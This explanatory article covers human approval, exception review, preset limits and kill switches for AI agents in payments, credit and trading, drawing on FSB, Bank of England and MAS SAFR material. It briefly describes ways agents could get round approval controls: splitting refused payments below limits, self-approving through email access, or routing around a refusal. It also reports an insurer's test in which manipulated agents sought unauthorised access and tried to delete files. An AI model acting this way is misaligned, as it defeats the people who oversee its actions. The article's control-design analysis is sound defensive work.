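# Human approval and exception review of AI actions in payments, credit and trading

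## How maker-checker and exception review work

Maker-checker is a control in banking and corporate finance in which one person or system, the maker, prepares an action such as a payment, a loan decision or a securities order, and a different person, the checker, must approve it before it takes effect. Banks also call it the four-eyes principle or dual control. The main alternative is exception review, in which most actions run without human review and people see only those that a rule or score has flagged. Firms have long used both, often side by side, to control the work of clerks and ordinary software. They now have to decide how to apply them to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan steps and act through software tools, for example by drafting or submitting a payment.

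The name "four eyes" translates the German *Vier-Augen-Prinzip*. The practice is older than the name. Bookkeepers separated the person who held the cash from the person who kept the accounts long before regulators required it. European banking law adopted a version for whole institutions in 1977, when the First Banking Directive required banks to have at least two people directing their business as a condition of their licence. Payments desks apply the same idea to individual transactions.

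### A supplier payment with two people

Suppose a manufacturer owes a packaging supplier £18,400. An accounts clerk, the maker, matches the invoice against the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery note, then enters the amount, the date and the supplier's bank details in the payment system. The system holds the entry in a queue of pending payments, and if anyone edits the amount or account number, the payment goes back to the start. The system also blocks the clerk from approving their own entries.

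A finance manager, the checker, then opens the queued payment. A careful checker compares it with the invoice and the bank details already on file, instead of just reading the clerk's entry. The checker then approves the payment, rejects it or returns it with a question. Once the payment is approved, the system releases it by sending the instruction to the bank. Some firms release payments immediately, while others release them in a batch at a fixed hour, which leaves a little time to reconsider. The system keeps a record of who entered the payment, who approved it, when, and on what documents, so that an auditor can reconstruct the decision months later.

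The split guards against honest errors, such as a transposed digit or an invoice entered twice, and against fraud by one person. A clerk who invents a supplier to pay himself needs a second person to approve the payment.

If the clerk gets 1 payment in 100 wrong and the manager misses 1 in 10 of those errors (both numbers are invented), only 1 payment in 1,000 goes out wrong. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the manager's misses are unrelated to whatever misled the clerk. A forged invoice good enough to fool the clerk will probably fool a manager who looks at the same invoice. Preventing fraud requires two people who are not colluding and a checker who can refuse without fear, which is doubtful when the maker is the checker's boss. For both errors and fraud, the checker needs the time and knowledge to look properly, and the arrangement depends heavily on both people having something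 to lose.

### The same payment under exception review

Under exception review, the same clerk enters the same £18,400 payment, and usually no person sees it again. Software applies a set of rules that check whether the amount is above a limit, the payee is new, the supplier's bank details have changed in the past month, or the firm has already paid an invoice with this number. The software may also compute a fraud score. Each rule or score has a threshold, the value at which an action goes to a person. If the payment crosses none of these thresholds, it goes out.

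Suppose the supplier changed its bank details last week, and the firm has a rule that flags payments after such a change. The firm can hold the payment until a person decides, which makes it a held exception. This payment then goes through maker-checker, except that the reviewer knows why it was flagged. The supplier has to wait for its money, and someone has to clear the queue before the bank's cut-off time.

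Alternatively, the firm can let the payment run and list it as an after-the-fact exception for someone to review the next morning. If the new account turns out to belong to a fraudster, the reviewer can call the bank, try to recover the money, block further payments to that account and tighten the rule. But the reviewer cannot stop the £18,400 payment, and with an instant transfer the money may have passed through several more accounts by morning.

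A policy document can describe both held exceptions and after-the-fact review as "human review", which makes it easy to miss that only a held exception gives a person the chance to prevent the loss. After-the-fact review makes sense where the firm can cheaply undo the action, or where any one loss is small and most of the benefit comes from preventing similar losses later.

The bigger difference is that if nobody acts, a payment stays in the queue under maker-checker but goes out under exception review unless it was flagged. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore in effect approving in advance every payment below it, including hidden errors, which are wrong payments that were neither flagged nor seen by anyone.

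The literature on AI oversight uses different terms for these designs. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, uses "human-in-the-loop" for human approval of every decision and "human-on-the-loop" for intervention periodically or only where necessary. The second term can cover both exceptions held for review and exceptions reviewed after the fact, so readers can't tell from it alone whether the reviewer can stop a payment.

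### When the maker is an AI agent

An AI agent can replace the clerk. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes nearly the same case, a warehouse system that detects an incoming delivery, retrieves the billing information and initiates the payment instruction under preset protocols. The queue, the approval screen and the audit record can all stay the same, but the process now has one person instead of two. The agent has no use for stolen money, but anyone who can alter its instructions or give it a doctored invoice has only one person left to get past.

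The agent is also much faster than the clerk. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a large insurer whose underwriters receive about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment. An AI system now drafts these assessments for the underwriters to review, and turnaround has fallen from 1–3 business days to about 45 seconds, which is too short to include much reading by a person. A regional bank in the same draft cut the time to generate a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes.

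An agent can enter payments faster than a clerk, but this does not make checking them any faster. If a clerk enters 60 payments a day and a manager spends four minutes checking each, the checking takes four hours. An agent that enters 3,000 a day creates 200 hours of checking, enough to occupy 25 people full-time. The firm would have needed the same 25 checkers when 50 clerks did this work, but a firm that bought the agent to save labour will be reluctant to keep them all. It will then either shorten each check or move to exception review. It could also cap the agent's output at what its checkers can read, but it would lose much of the benefit of buying the agent.

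Agents also make mistakes in a different pattern from people. A tired clerk may mistype one account number, but an agent that takes the wrong field of an invoice template for the account number may repeat the error on thousands of invoices that use the template. A checker who sees those invoices one at a time, or shares them out among colleagues, may never notice that the errors are connected. Agents can also be inconsistent. They run on large language models, which generate text by sampling from probabilities, so identical prompts can yield different results, as Davidovic and Tourpe point out. An agent that handled an invoice correctly on Monday may get the same invoice wrong on Tuesday. Firms can reduce this variability, but Davidovic and Tourpe do not think that makes a model rule-bound enough to authorise or settle payments.

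The errors may also affect more than one firm. At the February 2026 meeting of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), which the Bank of England convenes with industry, members noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can produce correlated failures within and between firms, even when the firms use different models. Maker-checker has never been much help against failures across firms, because each checker sees only one firm's queue.

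The explanation attached to a payment can also mislead the checker. A clerk who is unsure may leave a field blank or write "pls check" in the notes, which tells the checker that something may be wrong. An agent can attach a paragraph on why the invoice matches the order that is just as fluent when the match is wrong. The Financial Stability Board lists such confident but inaccurate output among the known failings of language models. It adds that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards its goal and make an error in any of them. A checker who reads only the final entry and the agent's summary does not check those steps. Automation bias, the well-known tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this problem worse.

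Finally, nobody can discipline the agent. A clerk who pays invoices carelessly risks a warning, a lost bonus or dismissal, and a dishonest one risks prison. These risks influence how clerks behave before any checker reviews their work. A firm can switch an agent off, narrow its permissions or replace the model behind it, but these measures fix problems rather than deter them. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms adapt their human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", which may help firms keep track of agents but does not create a deterrent. People therefore have to bear the responsibility, and there is little agreement on which people. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 38% of regulators would place primary responsibility for AI on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of financial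 firms. The firms' most common answer, at 35%, was to decide case by case.

Some in the industry conclude that firms will stop requiring human approval of each action. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records participants from regulated firms arguing that agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. Their point about volume is fair, but it applies much less to a firm that makes forty large payments a week. Supervisors also still expect human approval for some high-risk actions.

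### Recommending and executing

How much of this matters depends on whether the system can act by itself. A system that only recommends produces a draft, a score or a proposed decision, and a person has to act on it. A system that executes can submit the payment, book the loan or send the order. The word "agent" covers both, and the agent's access determines which kind it is. If its credentials can release a payment, it is an executing system, even if its instructions require it to wait for approval.

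Infor.pl's *Agenci AI już pracują w bankach. Ludzie wciąż patrzą im na ręce*, a Polish news report, describes a system at Lloyds Banking Group in Britain in which cooperating agents analyse suspected debit-card fraud and recommend an outcome, and staff make the final decision. The system supported staff on more than 10,600 cases in 90 days. By the bank's own data, over 90% of the recommendations were correct, and the number of cases in which staff changed the recommendation fell by 30%. That fall could mean that the recommendations improved or that staff began approving them without proper review.

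The line between maker-checker and exception review can blur when a person approves a rule. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a large bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud team approves every rule before it goes live. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the Financial Stability Board credits it with contributing to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year. This is formally maker-checker, but each approved rule then acts on a stream of payments that no person looks at, so one approval covers a very large number of decisions, and a bad rule would do damage at that scale.

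Davidovic and Tourpe would use the payment system's architecture to limit what AI agents can do. Agents would interpret what the user wants and plan how to get it, while fixed rules that give the same answer every time would handle authorisation and settlement. Davidovic and Tourpe think the main danger is letting adaptive systems make irreversible payments without proper controls, rather than probabilistic reasoning itself. Sheldon Mills of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK conduct regulator, wrote in a June 2026 review quoted by Banking Dive that as AI moves "from recommending to acting", the risk shifts from harm within one firm towards harm across the system.

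### How far firms have adopted agents

Most agents that financial firms use today appear to recommend actions rather than carry them out, although the headline adoption figures do not make this obvious. In the most quoted survey, conducted by the Cambridge centre between October 2025 and January 2026, 52% of 352 financial firms were actively adopting agentic AI. Reuters (2026) cited this figure in its report on the Financial Stability Board's draft. More than half of those adopters were still running pilots (29% of all firms, against 23% at a more advanced stage). Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). Participation was voluntary, the answers were self-reported, and the sample leans towards smaller firms, so the true share across the industry could well be lower.

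The Cloud Security Alliance's *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026) reported that 62% of financial organisations had deployed agents. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the survey covered 340 IT and security professionals between January and March 2026, and 93% of the firms with agents had given them some level of autonomy. A company that sells security software for AI commissioned the survey, and "some level" is too vague to show how much autonomy the agents had.

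The newest figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA and published in October, which received 196 responses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. It also cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Most of these agents recommend actions while people decide and execute, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Only 2% of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

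These percentages do not form a trend, since the surveys asked different people different questions. They also do not show how widely each firm uses agents, because a firm with one pilot counts the same as a firm with hundreds of agents. A Boston Consulting Group study of 26 systemically important banks, reported in Börsianer's *Banken* (2026), found that agents made up no more than a tenth of all AI applications at 88% of them. Agents that draft work for a person to approve are already common, but on this evidence agents that enter and release supplier payments by themselves are still rare.

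## Choosing which actions need approval before they run

A firm that lets an AI agent release payments or send orders can apply different controls to different kinds of action. It can hold a transfer to an unknown account until a person approves it, let routine supplier payments go out, and cap the total that leaves in a day. To choose the controls, the firm has to sort the agent's actions, mainly by whether it could reverse a wrong action and whether a person could recognise one in the time available.

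### Four designs compared

Approving every action is ordinary maker-checker. In exception review, a person checks exceptions either while they are held or after they have run. In the remaining design, preset limits with a kill switch, nobody reviews individual actions. Somebody decides in advance what the agent may do, such as pay up to £5,000 per payment and £50,000 per day to suppliers on an approved list, and software outside the agent blocks anything beyond those limits. A person watches the totals and can halt the agent. The delays and staffing below are typical patterns, not measurements.

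| Design | What the human decides | Delay | Staffing | Errors it catches | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Whether each action runs | Minutes to a day, on every action | Grows with the number of actions | Errors visible in a single action, including odd ones that no rule anticipates | Errors that mislead the checker too, and patterns that show only across many actions |
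| Held exceptions | Where the thresholds sit, then whether each flagged action runs | None for most actions, minutes to a day for flagged ones | Grows with the number of flags | Flagged errors, before any loss | Hidden errors, and flagged errors that the reviewer misses |
| After-the-fact exceptions | Where the thresholds sit, then whether to reverse a flagged action or change a rule | None | Grows with the number of flags, but reviewers can keep office hours | Flagged errors that the firm can still reverse, and later repeats of the same error | The first loss from any irreversible action, and hidden errors |
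| Preset limits with a kill switch | What the agent may do, how much of it, and when to halt it | None within the limits | A few people to watch, with someone on call whenever the agent runs | Actions outside the limits, and runaway volume | Every wrong action inside the limits, until somebody notices |

Firms can combine these. An agent that pays suppliers might run under a daily cap, with payments held for approval if the supplier's bank details have changed, and a weekly review of past payments for duplicates. Duplicates need their own check because limits only catch errors of size, speed or destination. An agent that pays an approved supplier's £3,000 invoice twice stays well inside the limits in the example above.

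The Financial Stability Board's June draft sorts oversight differently, into six forms. The first two are approval of every decision and intervention where necessary. The next two are "human-in-command", in which people set the agent's autonomy and guardrails, and the kill switch, which can mean a full shutdown or a gradual handover to human operation. Together, these last two come close to preset limits. In "AI-in-the-loop", software raises alerts for people to act on, and the draft suggests that firms may need this as their uses of AI multiply. The sixth form, "contestability", lets customers appeal decisions such as a declined loan. Appeals can correct errors that nobody in the firm noticed, but only when the customer notices and complains.

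### Five questions, in order

A firm can choose a design by asking five questions about each kind of action.

1. Can the firm undo the action? What counts is how much it would recover in practice. A right to request a transfer back is worth little once the recipient has emptied the account. If the firm can reverse the action fully and cheaply, after-the-fact review will usually do. Otherwise the control has to work before the action runs.
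2. How large is the loss? The firm should count everything the agent could do before anyone notices, and include losses that fall on customers. One mistaken £30 refund is trivial, but 20,000 of them cost £600,000. If the firm could bear even the repeated error, preset limits are probably enough.
3. Is there time for a person to judge? A supplier payment can usually wait until the afternoon, while some trading orders are useless after a few seconds. The firm also needs to know what waiting costs. If there is no time, it can tighten the limits until it can afford the worst loss they allow.
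4. Can a person tell right from wrong with the evidence available? A checker who can telephone the supplier can find out whether a new bank account is genuine. A checker who sees only a risk score and the agent's explanation of it mostly can't tell whether the score is right. In that case approval adds a delay and a signature, and the firm needs better evidence, a narrower task for the agent, or tests of the system as a whole.
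5. Does the law require a human decision? EU and UK rules, for instance, place conditions on some fully automated credit decisions. A legal requirement overrides a firm's preference for speed. The question still comes last, because a law can oblige a firm to involve a person without making that person able to judge. A firm that answered no to the fourth question and yes to this one has to fix the evidence.

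If an action is large and irreversible, leaves no time for human review and gives a reviewer no evidence to judge it by, none of the four designs controls it well. For such actions, the firm should limit the agent to making recommendations or not use it at all.

### Why after-the-fact review does not control an irreversible action

The loss from an error that an agent keeps repeating is roughly

L = r × t × a × (1 − q)

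where r is the number of wrong actions per hour, t the hours until someone stops them, a the average amount, and q the share of the money that the firm recovers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an agent reads the wrong field of an invoice template and sends 25 payments an hour, averaging £4,000, to the wrong accounts. If the next review comes 16 hours later, £1.6 million has gone. If the firm recovers a quarter of it, the loss is £1.2 million.

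After-the-fact review affects t, and a prompt reviewer may improve q a little. If the firm can reverse the action completely, q is 1 and the loss is zero whatever the other numbers are, so after-the-fact review suits reversible actions. For a single large transfer that the firm cannot recover, the whole loss occurs on release, so t has no effect and a reviewer who finds the transfer the next morning can only report it.

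The other designs affect different parts of the formula. A cap of £200,000 a day on payments to recently changed accounts would stop the faulty agent after two hours, even if nobody was awake. A kill switch also shortens t, but only once someone notices the problem, and it cannot recall payments already sent. A held exception prevents any loss from the flagged payment unless the reviewer approves it by mistake.

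After-the-fact review also loses its deterrent effect once AI agents replace clerks, who took more care when they expected an auditor to read the file. A firm can easily overlook this if the written procedure stays the same.

A firm can permanently lose data as well as money. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) summarises a case study from the Financial Stability Board's final report, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent attempted to delete data files. A morning report on deleted files is of little use unless there are backups.

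Firms can sometimes change the answer to the first question by delaying release. If an agent enters payments through the morning and the bank receives the batch at 4pm, a reviewer who looks at the flagged ones at 2pm can still cancel them. Reviewing exceptions then works almost like holding payments for approval, but it delays the payments by a few hours. Because the batch goes out at 4pm even if the reviewer is absent, the firm must also decide what happens to flagged payments that nobody has looked at.

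### Three actions as examples

The first example is a £12,000 transfer to a contractor the firm has never paid before. The firm may not get the money back, and £12,000 is a serious loss for most businesses. The invoice allows 30 days, so there is time for a review. A person can get good evidence by ringing the contractor on the number in the signed contract, which does not depend on the agent or the invoice. The law will seldom require a human decision here, but the other answers all favour holding the transfer for approval. A £40 refund to a new payee is also hard to recover, but limits can contain the loss without approval. The limits should apply to daily totals as well as single payments, because a fraudster who learns that payments under £50 go through will send many of them.

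A bank can reverse a cut in a customer's credit limit, say from £5,000 to £2,000, in seconds. But restoring the limit does not undo the costs and embarrassment that can follow when a card fails at a hotel desk or for a car repair. Each loss is small, but banks cut limits in large batches, and one wrong data field could affect 30,000 customers in a night. Delaying a cut by a day is usually safe unless the borrower is rapidly drawing on the account.

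The fourth question is the difficult one for a limit cut. A reviewer can check facts, such as whether the missed payment that prompted the cut happened, but nobody can tell from a single account whether a forecast that the borrower is 8% likely to default is correct. Approving 30,000 cuts one by one would therefore be slow and would leave the forecasts mostly untested. It makes more sense for a person to compare the run's size and make-up with earlier runs, read some of the cases, and then approve the whole run before it takes effect. The bank can hold the largest cuts for individual review, and it should give every customer a quick way to appeal. It must still provide a human decision where the law gives the customer a right to one.

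Suppose a British importer owes an American supplier $2 million in three months, and its treasury agent proposes an order to buy the dollars forward at a fixed price. This is a hedge, a trade meant to cancel a risk the firm already has. If the agent mistakenly sells $2 million forward instead, the importer will still have $4 million to buy rather than none. A 2% rise in the dollar would then cost it $80,000, twice what it would have lost with no hedge. The firm can reverse the trade, but only at the market price at that time, so it can't know in advance what that will cost.

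The importer should hold this order for approval, because a treasurer can check its direction and size against the invoice in a minute or two, and the importer can spare that time. A bank dealer who has just sold a client a large currency option may need to hedge within seconds, and in that case preset limits with a kill switch are the only workable design. The limits might allow only orders that reduce the bank's measured exposure, up to a maximum size and within a narrow band around the current price.

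Holding a hedge order for approval also leaves the firm exposed to the market, whereas holding a payment leaves the firm's money where it was. Halting a hedging agent with the kill switch may likewise leave half-finished positions that someone must manage by hand. Stopping to ask is therefore not always the safe choice in trading.

### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The Financial Stability Board published its twelve final practices on 15 October 2026, and the tenth covers human oversight. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report, firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and more intensive oversight "will be critical" in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek account, adds that the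 intensity of oversight should depend on the materiality and risk of each use, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. These factors are close to the five questions above, although speed and reversibility are not listed separately.

The Financial Stability Board's June draft was more detailed about payments. For agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money, it suggested human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, and audit trails of what agents do. It also suggested not giving agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. Elsewhere it suggested approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the task originally set. Requiring approval for steps outside the task is useful because it does not depend on the amount. For example, an agent set up to pay invoices should need approval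 to open a new account, even an empty one.

The Board also dropped the draft's idea of treating agents as "synthetic employees". The final text, as quoted by CNA, instead warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". If a firm only instructs an agent to ask for approval whenever a payment seems risky, the trigger depends on how the agent interprets "risky". A trigger in separate software avoids this problem by holding any payment above £10,000, regardless of how the agent assesses it.

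Approval triggers also go out of date. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning from the final report that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts. A firm should therefore reclassify an agent's actions when the agent gets access to a new tool, such as a foreign-exchange platform.

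The draft suggests that firms also define when to move between forms of oversight, based on performance. A firm might begin by requiring approval for every action, then hold only exceptions for review once the agent has performed well for a while. The approval rate is a poor measure of that performance because, as with the Lloyds figures, a high rate can come from an excellent agent or an inattentive checker. The draft tells firms to investigate when people consistently approve actions without changes.

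None of this is binding. DIGIT reports that the Board presents the practices as a framework that firms can adapt to their size and risks, with more extensive safeguards for large institutions and critical functions. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 is guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from models that are wrong or that a bank misuses. This is related, but a bank that has validated a model still has to decide who approves the payments the model proposes.

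### How SAFR checks a proposed action

The most concrete proposal for putting triggers outside the agent is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published it on 3 July 2026 with a group of financial institutions and technology companies. Fintech News Singapore reports that it covers agents that can act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. SAFR places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia summarises SAFR's components in *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, and the £18,400 packaging payment can show how they would fit together.

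1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A structured record, the "governance envelope", holds the intended action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. Here that means the amount, the supplier's account, the invoice and the purchase order.
2. The system checks the agent's identity against a registry of recognised agents. Nothing else happens until this check succeeds, so an unknown program cannot get a payment considered at all.
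3. The system retrieves the relevant controls from a repository, which is the firm's own rulebook. The firm draws these from its policies, regulation, product rules and any mandate that the user has given. Suppose one control allows supplier payments up to £25,000 and another requires a person to look at any payment to recently changed bank details.
4. A "disposition engine" evaluates the payment against those controls and settles on one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. The amount is acceptable but the bank details changed last week, so the engine escalates the payment to a person.
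5. An audit log records the decision. The system can add entries but not rewrite old ones, and any tampering leaves traces.

A firm could build any of the four designs this way. A rulebook that escalates every action produces maker-checker, and one that escalates only some produces held exceptions. Auto-execution within a mandate amounts to preset limits, though the firm would still want a kill switch. "Observe" presumably lets an action run but flags it for attention, which would make it an after-the-fact exception. The firm can therefore choose a design for each kind of action without building separate systems.

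The checkpoint depends on the firm's rulebook and the evidence in the envelope. If the firm wrote no control for changed bank details, the engine would execute the £18,400 payment and log it properly. If the agent misread the invoice, the envelope would contain the same error, which would go undetected unless a control compared it with a record from another source. Rajah & Tann Asia reports that firms have already applied SAFR to payments and treasury operations, where it is said to improve efficiency and reduce friction. Those benefits matter, but they don't show how many wrong payments SAFR stops.

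SAFR is not binding either, so banks in Singapore do not have to follow it. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is not regulatory guidance, a statement of what supervisors expect, or an indication of future guidance.

### The dispute over approving individual outputs

Regulators disagree about how much human approval achieves. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), published in May by the trade publication Risk.net, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought retaining overall accountability was more important than human approval. Firms at the Bank's roundtables had made a similar complaint and asked for more weight on testing and monitoring. SAFR is based on a similar premise, that agents now work too fast for practical human intervention.

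A person who approves outputs one at a time cannot see an error that only becomes visible across thousands of them, and may be approving from habit by the afternoon. Approval can also shift blame to the wrong person. When a bad payment goes out, the firm can point to the junior employee who clicked "approve" on 400 items that day, while the executive who decided that one employee could check 400 items avoids blame. Holding senior executives accountable is meant to prevent this.

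But making someone accountable for a loss does not itself stop a payment. It gives that person a reason to choose good controls, some of which will be approvals. It also requires regulators and firms to agree on who is accountable, and they have not. The Financial Stability Board's final text, published five months after the Risk.net report, asks for more human approval of agents' actions in high-risk uses. Most firms still behave as if they agree, since most agents in the Bank of England's survey only recommended actions.

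The two positions are compatible, since one can think that approving every output is a poor general control for AI and still want a person to approve a £2 million transfer. The June draft takes roughly this view. It reserves approval of every decision for cases where accuracy matters more than speed. It allows software to do some of the continuous monitoring, but says institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even then.

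Cost explains a good deal of the remaining disagreement. The agent from earlier enters 3,000 payments a day, and each takes four minutes to check. If a checker costs the firm £30 an hour (an invented figure, like the others here), each check costs £2, and checking everything costs £6,000 a day, or £1.5 million over 250 working days a year. If 1 payment in 500 is wrong and the checkers catch 80% of those, they find about five errors a day, at a cost of roughly £1,250 per error found. Checking every payment is worth the money if a typical error costs the firm £10,000, but not if it costs £100.

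A firm with forty large payments a week would spend £80 a week on the same four-minute checks. If even one of those payments is for £500,000, cost seems a poor reason not to check. Cost is therefore a much stronger objection to approving small, frequent actions than large, rare ones, and a threshold lets the firm treat the two differently. A payment held as an exception, however, may need ten minutes and a telephone call instead of four minutes at a screen, and the supplier waits in the meantime. If the rules flag 2% of the 3,000 daily payments, staff would spend ten hours a day reviewing 60 cases, with most of that time probably going to payments that turn out to be fine.

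The hard cases lie between the small refund and the £2 million transfer. Credit-limit cuts, for example, are too numerous for careful individual approval, but they matter too much to customers for the firm to rely only on preset limits on the AI. Whether such actions should need individual approval depends on what share of errors reviewers would catch. The officials who want more approvals have a strong argument if reviewers would catch 80%, but at 20% the firm would do better to spend the money on testing the model and handling appeals quickly.

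## Giving the approver authority the AI system does not control

A firm that holds a payment for approval still has to make sure that the approver can stop it. The approver may be the checker in maker-checker or the reviewer of a held exception. In either case, an approval looks the same in the audit record whether or not the approver was free to refuse. An approver has independent authority over an AI agent's actions if four things are true.

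1. The approver can refuse. The screen has a reject button, and the approver's job allows them to use it.
2. Refusal stops the action. The payment does not go out later, by another route or on the approval of someone more obliging.
3. Refusing costs the approver nothing. Compared with approving, it does not reduce their pay, hurt their appraisal or put them behind on a target.
4. Neither the AI system nor its owner can change the approver's rights or the approval rule. The owner is the person or team that runs the agent and answers for its results.

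A firm can check whether refusal works by rejecting a test payment and seeing whether the money still leaves. To find out how refusing affects approvers, it has to ask them and look at how it pays them. Approvers also need evidence that does not come from the AI agent, because the power to stop a payment is of little use if they can't tell which payments to stop.

### Setting up the approval

Suppose the manufacturer that owed £18,400 for packaging replaces its accounts clerk with an AI agent. The agent should have its own identity, with only the permissions its task needs. It has to read invoices, purchase orders and delivery notes, and create pending payments, but it does not need to edit suppliers' bank details or release payments. Giving it the clerk's old login would be quickest, but that login has probably collected permissions that nobody remembers granting, and the audit record would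 no longer show whether a person or the agent entered a payment.

Even with minimum permissions, a valid login does not make an action legitimate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that systems should authorise each action when the agent attempts it, instead of trusting the agent once at the start. If a fraudster hides a payment instruction in an invoice and the agent follows it, the login is valid, but nobody with authority over the firm's money asked for the payment. The review also argues that authority should only narrow as one agent passes work to another. An agent with a £5,000 limit should not be able to make a £10,000 payment by passing it to an agent with a higher limit. The review counts limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main unsolved problems.

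Approval rights should be kept in a different system from the one the agent works in. The manufacturer could use its bank's payment portal, where the bank keeps the list of signatories and sends no payment until one of them approves it. An instruction in the agent's prompt to wait for approval is much weaker, and so is an "approved" field in an accounting system that the agent can edit. The firm also has to check what else the agent can access. If the finance manager lets the same agent handle her email, and the portal emails approval links, the agent can approve its own payments.

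Nobody should approve a payment if they configured the agent or told it to make that payment. Ordinary payment software can miss this conflict because it only compares the user name that entered the payment with the one that approved it. If the finance manager tells the agent to pay a supplier and then approves the payment, the software sees two different names, although one person made both decisions. The software therefore has to record who instructed the agent and block that person from approving the payment too. This may leave a small firm with no eligible approver, in which case a director or an outside accountant could approve the larger payments.

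The finance manager will sometimes be ill or on holiday, and if nobody else can approve payments, someone will borrow her password. The firm should name a deputy in advance, with a separate login and the same independence from the agent. Software outside the agent should decide which of the two reviews each payment. Otherwise, after the manager refuses a payment, the agent could send it to the deputy, who may not know about the refusal.

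If neither of them responds in time, the payment should stay unsent. If the supplier charges 12% annual interest on late payments, a day's delay on £18,400 costs about £6. Releasing the payment without a review would be cheaper on average only if fewer than about 1 in 3,000 such payments were wrong and unrecoverable. A firm that held the payment because the bank details had changed can hardly assume the rate is that low.

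Doing nothing is riskier for some other actions, such as the importer's hedge. If an agent proposes freezing an account that a thief is emptying, waiting lets the theft continue. For these actions, the firm should choose a limited fallback in advance, such as a freeze of a few hours, and someone outside the agent's team should agree to it.

These controls fail if the agent's owner can edit the list of approvers or raise the threshold above which payments need approval. Such changes should require two people outside the owner's team and leave a record that neither can alter. The list of approved suppliers needs the same protection, because adding a supplier may exempt every later payment to it from approval. A system administrator could in principle grant themselves any right, but the firm can reduce that risk by barring administrators from creating payments and having someone else review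 their changes.

### What JPMorgan Chase told the Financial Stability Board

In its July 2026 comments on the Financial Stability Board's draft practices, JPMorgan Chase describes an agent as acting within a set scope, under authority that someone has delegated to it. Besides checking the agent's identity, a firm has to settle what the agent may do, in what circumstances, on whose authority and with what evidence.

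JPMorgan distinguishes between agents with independent identities, agents that represent a particular person, and agents that act as privileged parts of a system. If an agent represents the treasurer, for example, the treasurer should not approve its payments. The bank would also keep records that let an investigator reconstruct who authorised an action and how that authority passed from one agent to the next.

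JPMorgan suggests that firms define when an agent must stop, ask for confirmation or defer to a person, depending on the action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect on outsiders. A firm might prohibit some actions outright and require one or two human approvals for others. The bank calls human review an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions, but thinks it has practical limits where several agents work together, and wants automatic controls as well.

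JPMorgan is still building this framework, and its comments report no results. The bank wants identifiable people to own an agent, its approved use and its "control environment". It treats oversight as distinct from ownership, but it does not ask that the owner be unable to change the approval rule. A bank could follow the advice and still let the head of lending both own a lending agent and decide which of the agent's loans need approval.

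### How approvers lose authority

Shared credentials are the simplest way to lose independent authority. If two colleagues know each other's passwords, either of them can supply both approvals, and the audit record will show two people. Similarly, a developer may let an agent's login both create and release payments to make testing easier, then forget to remove the release permission before the agent goes live.

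Approvers also have less authority when they report to the business that wants the deal. Suppose an AI lending agent proposes a £3 million loan, and the credit officer who must approve it works for the head of lending, whose bonus depends on the amount lent. The officer has the formal right to refuse, but doing so would mean opposing the manager who writes their appraisal.

Speed targets have a similar effect, even when no one applies pressure. An approver who must clear 15 payments an hour has four minutes for each. If a refusal takes 20 minutes because it requires a phone call and a written reason, each one puts the approver four payments behind. An approver who wants to finish on time will learn to refuse only the obvious cases.

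Some approvers can only delay an action. When they reject a payment, the agent may split it into two payments of £9,200, each below the approval limit, or a director may release it that evening to keep the supplier happy. A director may have good reasons to overrule an approver, but the firm should record the decision under the director's name. It should also track how many refused payments went out and on whose authority, because an approver has little authority if nearly all refused payments still go out.

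### Maker and checker on paper at Punjab National Bank

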